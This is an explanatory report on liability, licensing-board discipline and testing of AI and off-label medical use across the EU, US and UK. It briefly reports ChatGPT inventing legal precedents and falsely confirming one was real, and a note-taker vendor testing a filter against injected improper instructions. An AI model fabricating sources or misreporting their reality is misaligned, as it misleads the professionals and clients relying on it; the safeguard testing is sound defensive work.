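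Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, which include technical documentation and an assessment of whether the system meets the law's requirements. A hospital that set up a general-purpose chatbot as a diagnostic tool for its wards could fall under this rule. A doctor who asked the chatbot one question about one patient probably would not, since she has hardly given the system a new purpose.

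The vendor, as the original provider, must normally help the new provider with information and technical access, unless the vendor had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

These duties have not started yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these regulated products.

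The AI Act is a safety law and gives an injured patient no right to compensation. Giorgetti and colleagues point out that it still influences who is liable, because it makes a human responsible for overseeing high-risk systems. A patient's lawyer could also cite a breach of Article 26 as evidence of negligence.

### Europe: foreseeable use

Patients in the EU will be able to seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even without proof of carelessness.

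Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the maker's instructions and warnings, but also the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's preamble says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and that a manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Under the RISE Act, by contrast, a thorough list of a product's limits meets most of the requirements for avoiding liability.

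In the case of the child's overdose, a European court would first consider whether the vendor could have foreseen that doctors would ask about children's doses. It could, since it had written a warning about such questions. The warning would still count in the vendor's favour, because people may expect less of a product when the vendor clearly discloses a gap in it. But the vendor could not reduce what it owed the family by blaming the paediatrician, and no contract could remove its liability to them.

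The vendor might also argue that its chatbot's answer is mere information, which the directive excludes from its definition of a product. It could cite a 2021 ruling by the EU's highest court that an Austrian newspaper was not liable under the old directive for a column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The family would reply that the product is the AI system, and that a system that produces dangerous doses is unsafe. The family has the stronger case, but the question is open.

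Clients of lawyers and financial advisers gain much less than patients. The directive covers harm to people but not lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026), so a client who loses a lawsuit because of an invented precedent would have to rely on ordinary national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left. Lawmakers have not agreed on whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

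Some countries will miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that five days before it, Austria's government had not yet sent its implementing bill to parliament. A directive normally binds companies only through national law, so patients there may have to wait.

### American bills that would make vendors pay

Several American proposals would increase developers' liability. The most developed is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would let individuals and attorneys general sue under federal law over defective AI, with a four-year time limit, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. It would also limit contract terms that waive liability. In August 2026, Steptoe listed both this bill and the RISE Act as having only been introduced.

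The AI LEAD Act addresses use beyond the vendor's limits more directly than the RISE Act does. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a deployer becomes liable if it substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it contrary to its intended use. Otherwise, it can ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and able to pay. A hospital would therefore have a strong reason to stay within the intended use. Much would depend on the word "intentionally", since a doctor who had never seen the vendor's limits could hardly have ignored them intentionally.

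Future of Life Institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026) describes a bill for state legislatures that would void contracts passing a leading developer's liability to others. The bill would also treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the model. A doctor who only asks the model an unsuitable question has not altered it, so the developer would still be treated as the manufacturer.

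In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would hold developers responsible for harm from their AI agents even if they had taken reasonable care. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the draft and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent was arguing for existing liability law instead of new rules. The RISE Act would exempt vendors from that existing law when their customers are professionals.

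Illinois legislators have considered a bargain closer to Lummis's. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), filed in February, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they published safety and transparency documents and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. In that case, its protection would at least depend on standards it had not written.

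## When do licensing boards discipline?

A state licensing board can discipline a doctor even if no patient came to harm or sued. Boards rarely treat off-label prescribing as misconduct in itself. They act when a doctor prescribes without an examination, keeps poor records, misleads a patient or ignores strong evidence against a treatment. No medical board appears to have publicly disciplined a doctor for using AI beyond its stated limits. Discipline over AI is much further along for lawyers, and courts have penalised many for filing citations that AI had invented.

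### What a medical board can do

State law defines professional misconduct and sets the penalties. A board can reprimand or fine a doctor, order training, audit records, restrict what the doctor may prescribe, and suspend or revoke the licence. It can't award money to an injured patient.

A case usually begins with a complaint from a patient, a relative or a colleague. Hospitals and malpractice insurers also have to report some events. The board's staff investigate, and if the board brings formal charges, the doctor can contest them at a hearing and then appeal to the courts. Washington State's board must prove its charges by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than a patient must meet in a malpractice suit. In many other states the board only has to show that the misconduct probably happened.

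### Seven patients who took ivermectin

The FDA approved the drug ivermectin for parasitic worms. In the second half of 2021, Richard Wilkinson, who ran a clinic in Yakima, Washington, prescribed it to seven patients for COVID-19. Merck, which makes the drug, had announced that February that its scientists had found no basis for expecting ivermectin to work against the disease.

In *Wilkinson v. Wash. Med. Comm'n*, Fearing (2025), writing for the Washington Court of Appeals, describes Wilkinson's treatment of seven patients, two of whom died. Wilkinson prescribed ivermectin to a couple, both aged 84, after speaking to one of them by telephone. He gave a 17-year-old hydrogen peroxide to inhale. When a 91-year-old man said he was taking ivermectin paste made for animals, Wilkinson did not tell him to stop. He also prescribed the man a steroid without noting that it increased the risk of bleeding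 for someone on a blood thinner. Wilkinson recorded no adequate reason for most of these prescriptions, and his notes did not show that he had told the patients the use was off-label or discussed the alternatives.

The Washington Medical Commission, the state's board, received complaints between August and December 2021, charged Wilkinson in June 2022 and held a five-day hearing in April 2023. One complaint came from John Maxwell, a hospital doctor who had treated one of the patients. Maxwell testified that he did not think ivermectin itself did much harm, but he worried that patients who trusted it would delay treatments that worked. Most of those treatments had to start within about ten days of the first symptoms.

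The commission put Wilkinson on probation for at least five years, fined him $15,000, ordered a competency evaluation and yearly audits, and barred him from prescribing ivermectin for unapproved uses. It also disciplined him for his blog, which called the pandemic a scam. In September 2025 the Court of Appeals upheld the findings about patient care, reversed the discipline for the blog on free-speech grounds, and told the commission to reconsider the penalties.

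Under Washington's statute, a doctor who uses a "nontraditional treatment" does not commit misconduct unless the treatment injures a patient or creates an unreasonable risk of harm. Poor records and missing consent were a large part of the case against Wilkinson, but his choice of drug also counted against him. An expert testified that by the summer of 2021 a reasonably prudent physician would not have prescribed ivermectin for COVID-19.

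That judgment concerned the evidence for ivermectin, not its label. Hospitals gave several of the same patients dexamethasone, a steroid whose American label doesn't list COVID-19 either. A large trial in 2020 had shown that dexamethasone saved lives, and nobody charged the hospital doctors. The commission had blurred this distinction in a September 2021 statement, which said the commission relied on FDA approval as the standard of care for COVID-19 drugs. Taken literally, that standard would have ruled out dexamethasone too.

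### Missing records and an allergy machine

Other ivermectin cases also involved more than the choice of drug. The commission restricted the licence of another Washington doctor, Guito Wingfield, who had prescribed ivermectin to five patients. According to Becker's *Washington physician's license restricted for ivermectin prescriptions*, the commission found that he had failed to document sufficient reason for the prescriptions, tell patients that the use was off-label or properly analyse the risk.

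In Minnesota, the board reprimanded a physician assistant, Matthew Trom, after three people reported him. The Star Tribune reports that he left ivermectin prescriptions out of patients' records because of what he saw as "an intense controversy" over the drug. He believed the treatment was reasonable, but a doctor who later read those records would not have known that the patients were taking ivermectin.

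A Texas case was mainly about who may treat a patient in hospital. McKay (2025), in *Texas Doctor Vows Court Battle After Ivermectin Sanction*, reports that the state's board reprimanded Mary Talley Bowden, a doctor who had arranged for ivermectin to reach a patient in intensive care. Bowden told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that she had followed a court order, which the hospital had defied by refusing her permission to practise there. She said she would appeal.

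The closest precedent for AI may be the case of Geoffrey Ames, a Washington doctor who led patients to believe that a biofeedback device could diagnose and treat allergies. The FDA had not approved the device for either purpose, and it could do neither. In 2009 the state's supreme court upheld the board's finding that Ames had put his patients at risk. A board could use this decision against a doctor who relied on a chatbot for diagnoses it was incapable of making, but the decision would be much less useful against a doctor whose chatbot was usually right.

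### How rarely boards act

The Washington Post asked medical boards across the country for their records and reported in 2023 that the boards had penalised at least 20 doctors over COVID-19 misinformation since January 2020. Five of them lost or gave up their licences. The count includes doctors who misled patients about vaccines as well as those who prescribed unproven drugs, so the number disciplined over off-label prescribing was probably smaller.

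The law professor Richard Saver examined 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states between 2020 and 2023. Negligence made up 29 percent of the offences, poor record-keeping 15 percent and inappropriate prescribing 14 percent. Misinforming patients made up only 0.3 percent, and misinforming the public 0.1 percent.

Board members and doctors told reporters for the Investigative Reporting Workshop's *The harms of covid misinformation* that boards hold back because they are reluctant to interfere with doctors' medical judgment or free speech, and because off-label prescribing is common. Boards mostly depend on complaints, and a patient who believes in a treatment is unlikely to complain about it, so low numbers of disciplinary actions don't show that there was little misconduct.

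### Laws that protect off-label prescribers

Some legislators thought the boards had gone too far. A Missouri law of June 2022 bars the state's medical and pharmacy boards from disciplining anyone for "lawfully" prescribing or dispensing ivermectin or the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for human use (KCUR, *Gov. Parson signs law shielding Missouri doctors who prescribe ivermectin or hydroxychloroquine*, 2022). The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, which supported the law, argued in *Missouri Enacts Good Law to Protect Prescription of Hydroxychloroquine* that doctors had been "unfairly targeted".

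The law would probably have protected Wilkinson's choice of ivermectin, but not his poor records, his failure to discuss alternatives or his silence about the animal paste. It also removed a safeguard, because a Missouri pharmacist may not contact the doctor or patient to dispute whether either drug works unless one of them asks (Latner, *Missouri Law Prevents Pharmacists From Disputing Ivermectin Efficacy With Physicians*). The clause Latner quotes covers only efficacy, so a pharmacist could presumably still warn of a dangerous interaction.

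New Hampshire passed a broader law the same year. Citizens Count's *HB 1466 (2022)* explains that it lets doctors, physician assistants and senior nurses prescribe any FDA-approved drug off-label, but requires the patient's informed consent in some circumstances. This design seems better because it doesn't single out two drugs and it addresses a failing that boards punish.

The critics argue more broadly that boards punished dissent. Washington's commission charged two doctors, Richard Eggleston and Thomas Siler, over articles and blog posts about the pandemic, then withdrew the charges in 2026 without a hearing. tdefender's *Supreme Court Rejects Appeal in COVID 'Misinformation' Case*, a newsletter article from Children's Health Defense, quotes their lawyer calling the withdrawal "the win." The group had joined the doctors in a federal lawsuit, which the US Supreme Court declined to hear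 in May. California had also passed a law letting its board discipline doctors for COVID-19 misinformation, but repealed it after a court blocked it.

The boards replied that they were protecting patients. In its 2021 statement, the commission promised to assess COVID-19 care "in the same manner as any other disease process". The Washington State Office of the Attorney General called the two doctors' posts false, including claims that ivermectin was a safe and effective treatment for COVID-19.

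The critics have a strong case about public statements but a much weaker one about patient care. In Wilkinson's appeal, the court found that the commission had not shown that his blog harmed anyone, and the patients who testified said they had never read it. The court upheld every finding about his treatment of seven patients.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), the Supreme Court sided with a counsellor who challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The doctors' lawyer argues that advice to patients now has full free-speech protection. If other courts agree, boards may find it harder to discipline a doctor for bad advice alone, whether the doctor or a chatbot wrote it. The ruling should matter less for prescribing, which is an act as well as speech.

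### The boards' position on AI

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the country's 69 medical and osteopathic boards but does not discipline anyone itself. In April 2024 it adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The policy does not bind the boards, which are the agencies that can act against doctors who use AI (JD Supra).

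The FSMB holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI, even if, according to Law360, a hospital or other employer supplied the system. Under its policy, doctors should know how their tools work and what data developers trained them on. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give her own reason for doing so. If she has none, she may have fallen below the standard of care "no matter how positive the outcome may be", whereas a malpractice plaintiff has to prove an injury.

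If nobody can trace how an AI system reached its answer, the doctor does not have to explain the calculation. She should still offer a reasonable interpretation of the result and explain why acting on it or ignoring it was competent care.

The policy has no separate rule about a vendor's stated limits. It recommends closer scrutiny the more a tool's function resembles the practice of medicine. By that measure, a doctor who treats a stroke alert as a diagnosis should face more scrutiny than one who uses it to decide which scan to read first.

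Under the policy, doctors who reject an AI recommendation are expected to record their reason, which is generally that following it would have fallen below the standard of care. Treating the AI's advice as the default is a poor fit for untested uses. If nobody has tested a system on children, a paediatrician should be able to disregard its advice for that reason alone.

Boards may first encounter AI through medical records. Inadequate records were the basis for 6 percent of board discipline from 2015 to 2019, and the FSMB warns that doctors will probably be held responsible for errors in notes that AI writes. A doctor who signed a note containing one of Whisper's invented drugs could therefore face a complaint even if nobody prescribed it.

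Most boards are at an early stage in dealing with AI. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a presentation that an FSMB lawyer gave in a personal capacity in August, reports that the minutes of 63 boards show only 24 had put AI on an agenda since 2023. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a group to draft recommendations, particularly on AI that works with little or no supervision by a doctor, according to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (FSMB, 2026). In December it called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions on its own. Landi (2026), in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, notes that state boards would still have to adopt its recommendations.

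### Lawyers and invented citations

When an American lawyer misuses AI, the judge in the case can fine the lawyer or strike out a filing. The state's disciplinary system, which usually answers to the state supreme court, can suspend or end the lawyer's right to practise.

In the best-known case, the sanction came from a judge. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. When Avianca argued that he had sued too late, one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents, and it invented several. Another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the precedents.

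Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, and Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and its reply was yes. Mata's lawyers then submitted text generated by ChatGPT as excerpts from the decisions.

In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He wrote that there was "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool. He objected that the lawyers had not checked the AI's output and had kept defending the invented cases after the court questioned those cases.

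Later that year, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended the lawyer Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest stayed on condition that he complete two years of probation. Crabill had put ChatGPT's citations in a motion without reading the cases, and discovered before the hearing that some were false. He didn't tell the court, and when the judge hearing the motion raised the problem, he blamed an intern. He had broken the rules on competence, diligence and honesty, and the lie probably accounts for much of the penalty.

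### The count so far

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, tracks such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, roughly 90 percent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had tripled to 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

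Of the 50 most recent decisions in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned private lawyers. Others involved judges, a prosecutor and an arbitrator. Judges referred two of the 18 lawyers to a bar and ordered a third to send it the decision, so most of these cases had not yet put a licence at risk.

Penalties vary widely. Some lawyers received only a warning, while the Alabama Supreme Court ordered one lawyer to pay $17,200, restricted their future filings and referred them to the bar. In a Georgia murder case, invented precedents appeared in the work of both the prosecutor and the trial judge. The state's supreme court threw out the judge's order and barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

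### The wrong tool, or no checking?

Courts have mostly punished lawyers for failing to check AI output rather than for choosing a chatbot. In April 2026, judges sanctioned three lawyers over false citations linked to products from established legal publishers. One had used CoCounsel and paid $1,001, and the other two had used LexisNexis tools and paid $2,500 each. Some lawyers whose AI tool the court did not identify paid $1,000 or $1,500, so buying a product made for legal research gave no obvious protection.

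UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of answers, even though they look up real documents before responding. The researchers ran their tests in 2024, and newer versions may do better. The library also describes a recent change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

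The choice of tool still matters under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512. To be competent, a lawyer needs a reasonable understanding of what the particular AI tool can and can't do, though she may rely on someone else's expertise. How much she must check its output depends on the tool and the task. She must carefully review anything she files in court, including the citations.

The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who wants AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already compared its summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate, she may not have to read every contract in full. Her own test can therefore justify a use that the vendor has not tested. A vendor's warning that the tool handles a certain kind of contract badly would count against her, because a competent lawyer should know about such a limit.

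The lawyers' cases may make AI look riskier in law than in medicine because false citations are unusually easy to catch. The opposing lawyer has a reason to look each one up, and anyone with a legal database can see that a case doesn't exist. Nobody has the same incentive to check a doctor's notes, and a wrong diagnosis can look plausible. Bad legal advice that never reaches a court is also likely to escape notice.

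### What a board can do that a lawsuit can't

A licensing board can discipline a doctor before any patient is injured. Suppose a paediatrician regularly asks a chatbot for children's doses and does not check them, although the vendor warns that nobody has tested it on children. Pharmacists have caught every error so far, so no family has a malpractice claim, but one of the pharmacists could still complain to the board. If the board found an unreasonable risk, it could order the doctor to check every dose against a standard reference, and it could audit her records for a year. A malpractice award might compensate one family without requiring her to change how she practises.

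Boards are slow, however. Wilkinson's commission received its first complaint about him in August 2021 and issued its order two years later. His final penalty was still undecided in September 2025. An AI vendor might replace its model several times in that period.

Boards also lack expertise in AI. Courts let them rely on their members' medical knowledge when judging a doctor's care, but few members could tell from a model card whether a system was fit for a particular patient. Boards could hire experts, as Washington's commission did on infectious disease. The FSMB has suggested that it write guides to the capabilities and limits of common AI tools, which would help smaller boards.

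Boards have a harder time finding out what happened when a doctor relied on a chatbot. A board can demand the doctor's records, but the conversation may exist only on the doctor's phone or the vendor's computers. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) wants developers to design tools that boards can audit, so that boards can judge whether a doctor was right to rely on the output. Boards can't compel vendors to do this, but they could expect doctors to keep a copy of any AI advice they act on.

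Boards have little authority over the companies. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board wanted the state to halt a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions. The state's AI office had authorised the pilot, and the state declined to suspend it. Campaigners asked in Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) whether such systems are now practising medicine without a licence.

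A state can sue a vendor whose chatbots pose as licensed doctors, as Pennsylvania did with Character.AI in May 2026. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, found that bots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. But a suit over impersonation would not apply to a vendor whose product gives a doctor bad advice while openly presenting itself as software.

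Medical boards don't generally regulate hospitals. In the invented case of the 15-year-old with a stroke, the board could discipline the emergency doctor for trusting the lack of an alert, but it could not order the hospital to stop running software meant for adults on children's scans.

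## How do untested uses become tested ones?

An off-label use becomes a tested one when somebody pays for a study. Drug makers seldom do so voluntarily, so American law both rewards and requires studies of drugs in children. Insurers add pressure by refusing to pay for some unproven uses. AI has few equivalent incentives or requirements. Hospitals can test a system on their own patients and vendors can study their usage logs, but the results may be out of date as soon as the vendor updates the model.

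### Rewards and orders for studies in children

For most drugs, a new use reaches the label only if the maker expects a supplemental application to be profitable. In 1997, Congress passed the first incentive for makers to study drugs in children. Before then, more than 80 percent of approved drugs had no labelling specific to children, according to the FDA. Two laws now operate in parallel, as FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) explains.

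Under the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act, the FDA sends a drug's maker a written request for particular studies in children, and a maker that carries them out gets six more months of exclusive sales. The extension also covers the drug's adult uses, so it can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars even if few children take the drug. The maker gets it even if the studies show that the drug doesn't work in children, which removes much of the risk that deters makers from testing other new uses. An old drug with no exclusivity left doesn't qualify for the extension, so the FDA and the National Institutes of Health have a separate programme for such drugs.

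The Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA) of 2003 lets the FDA require the makers of certain new drugs to study those drugs in children, and the makers get nothing in return.

| Legal basis | Paediatric label changes, 1998–2024 |
|---|---|
| Duty only | 838 |
| Reward only | 261 |
| Both | 132 |
| An earlier FDA rule, which a court struck down | 48 |
| Programme for off-patent drugs | 34 |
| Total | 1,313 |

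PREA's duty accounts for most of the changes, but it applies only to the condition for which the FDA approved the drug. In the Rutgers University study of children's office visits, the usual reason for an off-label order was that the label did not cover the child's condition. PREA can't require studies of those uses, although the FDA can request them under the incentive law. PREA also exempts drugs for rare diseases, but since 2020 that exemption has not covered targeted cancer drugs relevant to childhood cancers. In the first five years after that change, drug makers planned 73 paediatric studies under it, 59 of which would previously have been exempt or waived.

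The required studies are often late. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 166 drugs approved between 2011 and 2023. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, makers had finished 55 percent, including 24 percent by the original deadline. Under the original deadlines, makers would have finished all the required studies for 90 percent of the drugs within ten years of approval. At ten years, about 53 percent of the drugs had at least some paediatric information from these studies on their labels.

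Findings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took the longest to reach the label, an average of 8.3 years, compared with 5.7 years for new approvals for children. The size of the gap is uncertain because the negative findings covered only seven drugs, but doctors may have kept prescribing those drugs to children in the meantime.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid, because few children have any one disease and parents who can already get the drug have little reason to enroll their child in a trial. Weak enforcement probably contributes too. As of December 2025, PREA barred the FDA from fining a drug maker that missed its deadline. The agency can publish non-compliance letters, and its table of them has 195 entries, according to PharmaNow's *FDA publishes 195-entry PREA non-compliance letter table*.

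### Insurers as a gate

Insurers can demand evidence even when the FDA can't. Since 1993, federal law has required Medicare to cover an off-label use of a cancer drug if a recognised compendium supports it. One such compendium comes from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centres. Its panels grade each use by the strength of the evidence and how far their members agree. Medicare accepts the top two grades and rejects the lowest. Medicare's regional contractors may also approve a use based on journal articles.

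An oncologist may lawfully prescribe a drug that no compendium supports, but few patients could pay $10,000 a month for it themselves. The insurer therefore examines the evidence before each patient's treatment. A negligence suit comes afterwards, and only if a patient is injured, finds a lawyer and can prove causation. A doctor whose unproven treatments merely fail to help may never be sued, but an insurer can still refuse to pay for them.

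This check depends on the quality of the compendia. In 2009 Amy Abernethy and colleagues reviewed how compendia handled off-label cancer drugs and found that the compendia cited little current evidence and had no systematic way to update it. Compendia can also differ from the FDA. In 2011 the FDA withdrew its approval of bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because later trials had not shown that patients lived longer. The NCCN kept the use in its compendium, and Medicare continued to pay.

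Off-label uses of cheap drugs mostly go unchecked. Medicare's rules for ordinary prescriptions also require support in a compendium, but the pharmacy's claim doesn't usually state the diagnosis, and checking it could cost more than a month's supply of gabapentin. This helps explain how off-label uses with little evidence became so common.

### Registries and public trials

An insurer can also pay for an unproven use on condition that doctors help to study it. In 2006, Medicare began covering PET scans for many cancers if doctors reported each patient's treatment plan from before and after the scan to a registry, a database that collects the same facts about every patient. In the first year, doctors changed their plans after about 36 percent of nearly 23,000 scans. Medicare widened its coverage in 2009. However, the registry had no comparison group, and it recorded the treatment doctors intended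 to give but not whether patients lived longer. Gupta (2012), in *Studying the Issue of Off-label Prescribing in Primary Care*, suggested that the agency that runs Medicare also collect data on the harms and benefits of common off-label drug uses.

Public funders can pay for a proper comparison when no company would profit from one, as the National Eye Institute did for bevacizumab. In the publicly funded British RECOVERY trial, hospitals randomly assigned COVID-19 patients to one of several existing drugs or to usual care, and staff filled in only short forms. Within about three months, the trial showed that dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated patients from 41 to 29 percent. It also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors around the world were prescribing, did not reduce deaths. Few untested uses are urgent enough to get a trial on this scale.

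Most uses of AI don't need an insurer's approval. An insurer pays the same for a consultation whether or not the doctor asks a chatbot, and the chatbot doesn't appear on the claim. A few devices are exceptions. In 2020 Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient, for a limited period, when they used Viz.ai's stroke software, after the company presented evidence that patients were treated sooner.

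### Testing on local patients

The simplest counterpart for AI is local validation, in which a hospital tests a system on its own patients before relying on it. Staff can run the system on old records, or on current patients without showing doctors the output, and then compare its answers with what the patients turned out to have.

In 2021, a University of Michigan team published a test of a model sold by Epic, the hospital's records supplier, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The test covered more than 38,000 hospital stays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Hundreds of hospitals had been using the model, which Epic has since revised.

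In *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues (2026) describe a similar but smaller drop in the performance of a system that screens for Parkinson's disease from recorded speech. It scored 0.89 on the same scale when researchers trained and tested it on a random split of one set of recordings, but 0.82 and 0.78 on patients from clinics outside its training data. The review also found systematic differences between competing stroke programs, so a hospital can't assume that one product's test results apply to another.

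Local tests have two main limits. The first is that a single hospital may see too few cases. If the hospital in the case of the 15-year-old tested its stroke tool on 30 children and the tool caught the clot in all of them, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 percent. A hospital that treats two such children a year would need 15 years to collect 30 cases. Children's hospitals would have to pool their scans, much as a registry does.

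Accuracy also doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. Zahran and colleagues cite a trial of 243 patients at four American stroke centres, in which software that detected clots and alerted the team cut the time to treatment by 11 minutes. In another study, software that flagged bleeding in the brain did not speed up radiologists' reports. To know whether a tool helps, a hospital has to measure what happens after the alert.

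### Why an update can undo a test

A local test applies to one version of a system. Suppose a hospital runs a stroke tool on 200 scans that show a clot, and it misses 20, including 2 of the 40 from patients under 50. The vendor then releases a version that misses 16 of the same scans, including 8 from patients under 50. The overall miss rate has fallen from 10 to 8 percent, but the rate for younger patients has risen from 5 to 20 percent. The vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement, while anyone relying on the hospital's old figures would underestimate the chance of a missed clot in a younger patient.

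The hospital could rerun its 200 scans on each new version before switching, if the vendor gives notice and keeps the old version available. This is difficult with many products because they run on another company's general-purpose model. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), from the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, says changes in these underlying models are hard to trace to distinct events. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can also make a test out of date, even if the software hasn't changed.

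Staff behavior can also change over time. If an AI note-taking tool is nearly always right, doctors may stop reading its notes carefully and miss the remaining errors. A test done in the first month, when everyone was still checking, would then underestimate the risk a year later.

### Change plans

The FDA handles updates to cleared devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. The maker submits a plan with its application. The plan must describe the changes the maker expects to make, their risks and benefits, how the maker will test each change, and what result counts as a pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application.

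These plans mostly keep an existing use safe rather than test new ones, because the device has to stay within its intended use. FDA guidance allows limited extensions, for example to a subgroup of patients once the maker has enough data on them. A maker could therefore plan from the start to collect children's scans and later extend the device to children.

Britain has published draft rules for such plans. They would apply only to devices that an outside body assesses, which excludes most of the lowest-risk devices because their makers certify them themselves. The MHRA's AI Airlock programme worked through how a plan might operate for Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that summarises patients' hospital stays at discharge. The tool's plan covers changes to the model's instructions, the reference data and the underlying model. A change can go ahead only after the new version passes checks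 for problems such as invented or missing facts, and the same measures are monitored afterwards.

DeepX AI is a skin cancer tool in the programme. If its maker stopped requiring a doctor to confirm each result, the model would stay the same but the risk could be very different. The MHRA therefore concludes that nobody can judge the importance of a change from its technical type alone.

### The AI Airlock workshop

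Regulators, clinicians, companies, academics and patient representatives discussed how to keep language models within their intended purpose at a workshop held by the AI Airlock on 5 February 2026. The MHRA published an account of the workshop in June, as its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) announced. The account, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, records what participants said and states that it is not MHRA policy.

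The participants discussed two products, TORTUS and Nu. TORTUS listens to consultations and drafts notes and letters. Its maker had at the time certified it as a Class I device, the lowest risk class. The question was when a note-taker starts to influence diagnosis. Nu, from the online health company Numan, is a health coach sold as a wellness product. Numan planned to let it explain customers' blood tests, which participants thought could make it a medical device.

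They agreed that a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" is not enough, and that regulators should judge a product by what it does. To them, telling a user "You have this disease" looked like medical advice even with a disclaimer. They wanted makers to add technical guardrails, such as limiting answers to approved topics, switching off diagnostic output in non-clinical tools, or sending users to a professional when they describe something dangerous.

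Participants also suggested a channel for reporting devices used outside their intended purpose, perhaps modelled on how researchers report software security flaws. This would fill a gap, because incident systems mostly collect reports after an injury or malfunction. A nurse could use the new channel before anyone was hurt, for example to report that colleagues were treating a note-taker's summary as a diagnosis.

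Participants saw a drawback to strict guardrails. A patient who gets no answer from a regulated product may ask a general-purpose chatbot without those limits, so the guardrail could leave the patient with less protection. They "strongly recommended" that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. That would be hard to enforce, and it would take away good answers from people who have no doctor to ask. It would also benefit companies that sell regulated products. A better guardrail might explain what the product has not been tested on and say where to get help.

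### What vendors can learn from their own records

TORTUS then measured how often its notes strayed outside its purpose, and MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) gives the results. An AI model checked each note for passages that the conversation did not support and that could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another decision. In one test, a note included advice the doctor had never given about when to seek help.

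TORTUS has two safeguards. One removes unsupported statements from the note, and the other blocks improper instructions that a user types in. The company tried them on real consultations and on test cases to which it had added such instructions.

| Safeguards in use | Test notes flagged | Real notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Instruction filter only | 42% | 30% |
| Unsupported-statement filter only | 13% | 17% |
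| Both | 10% | 20% |

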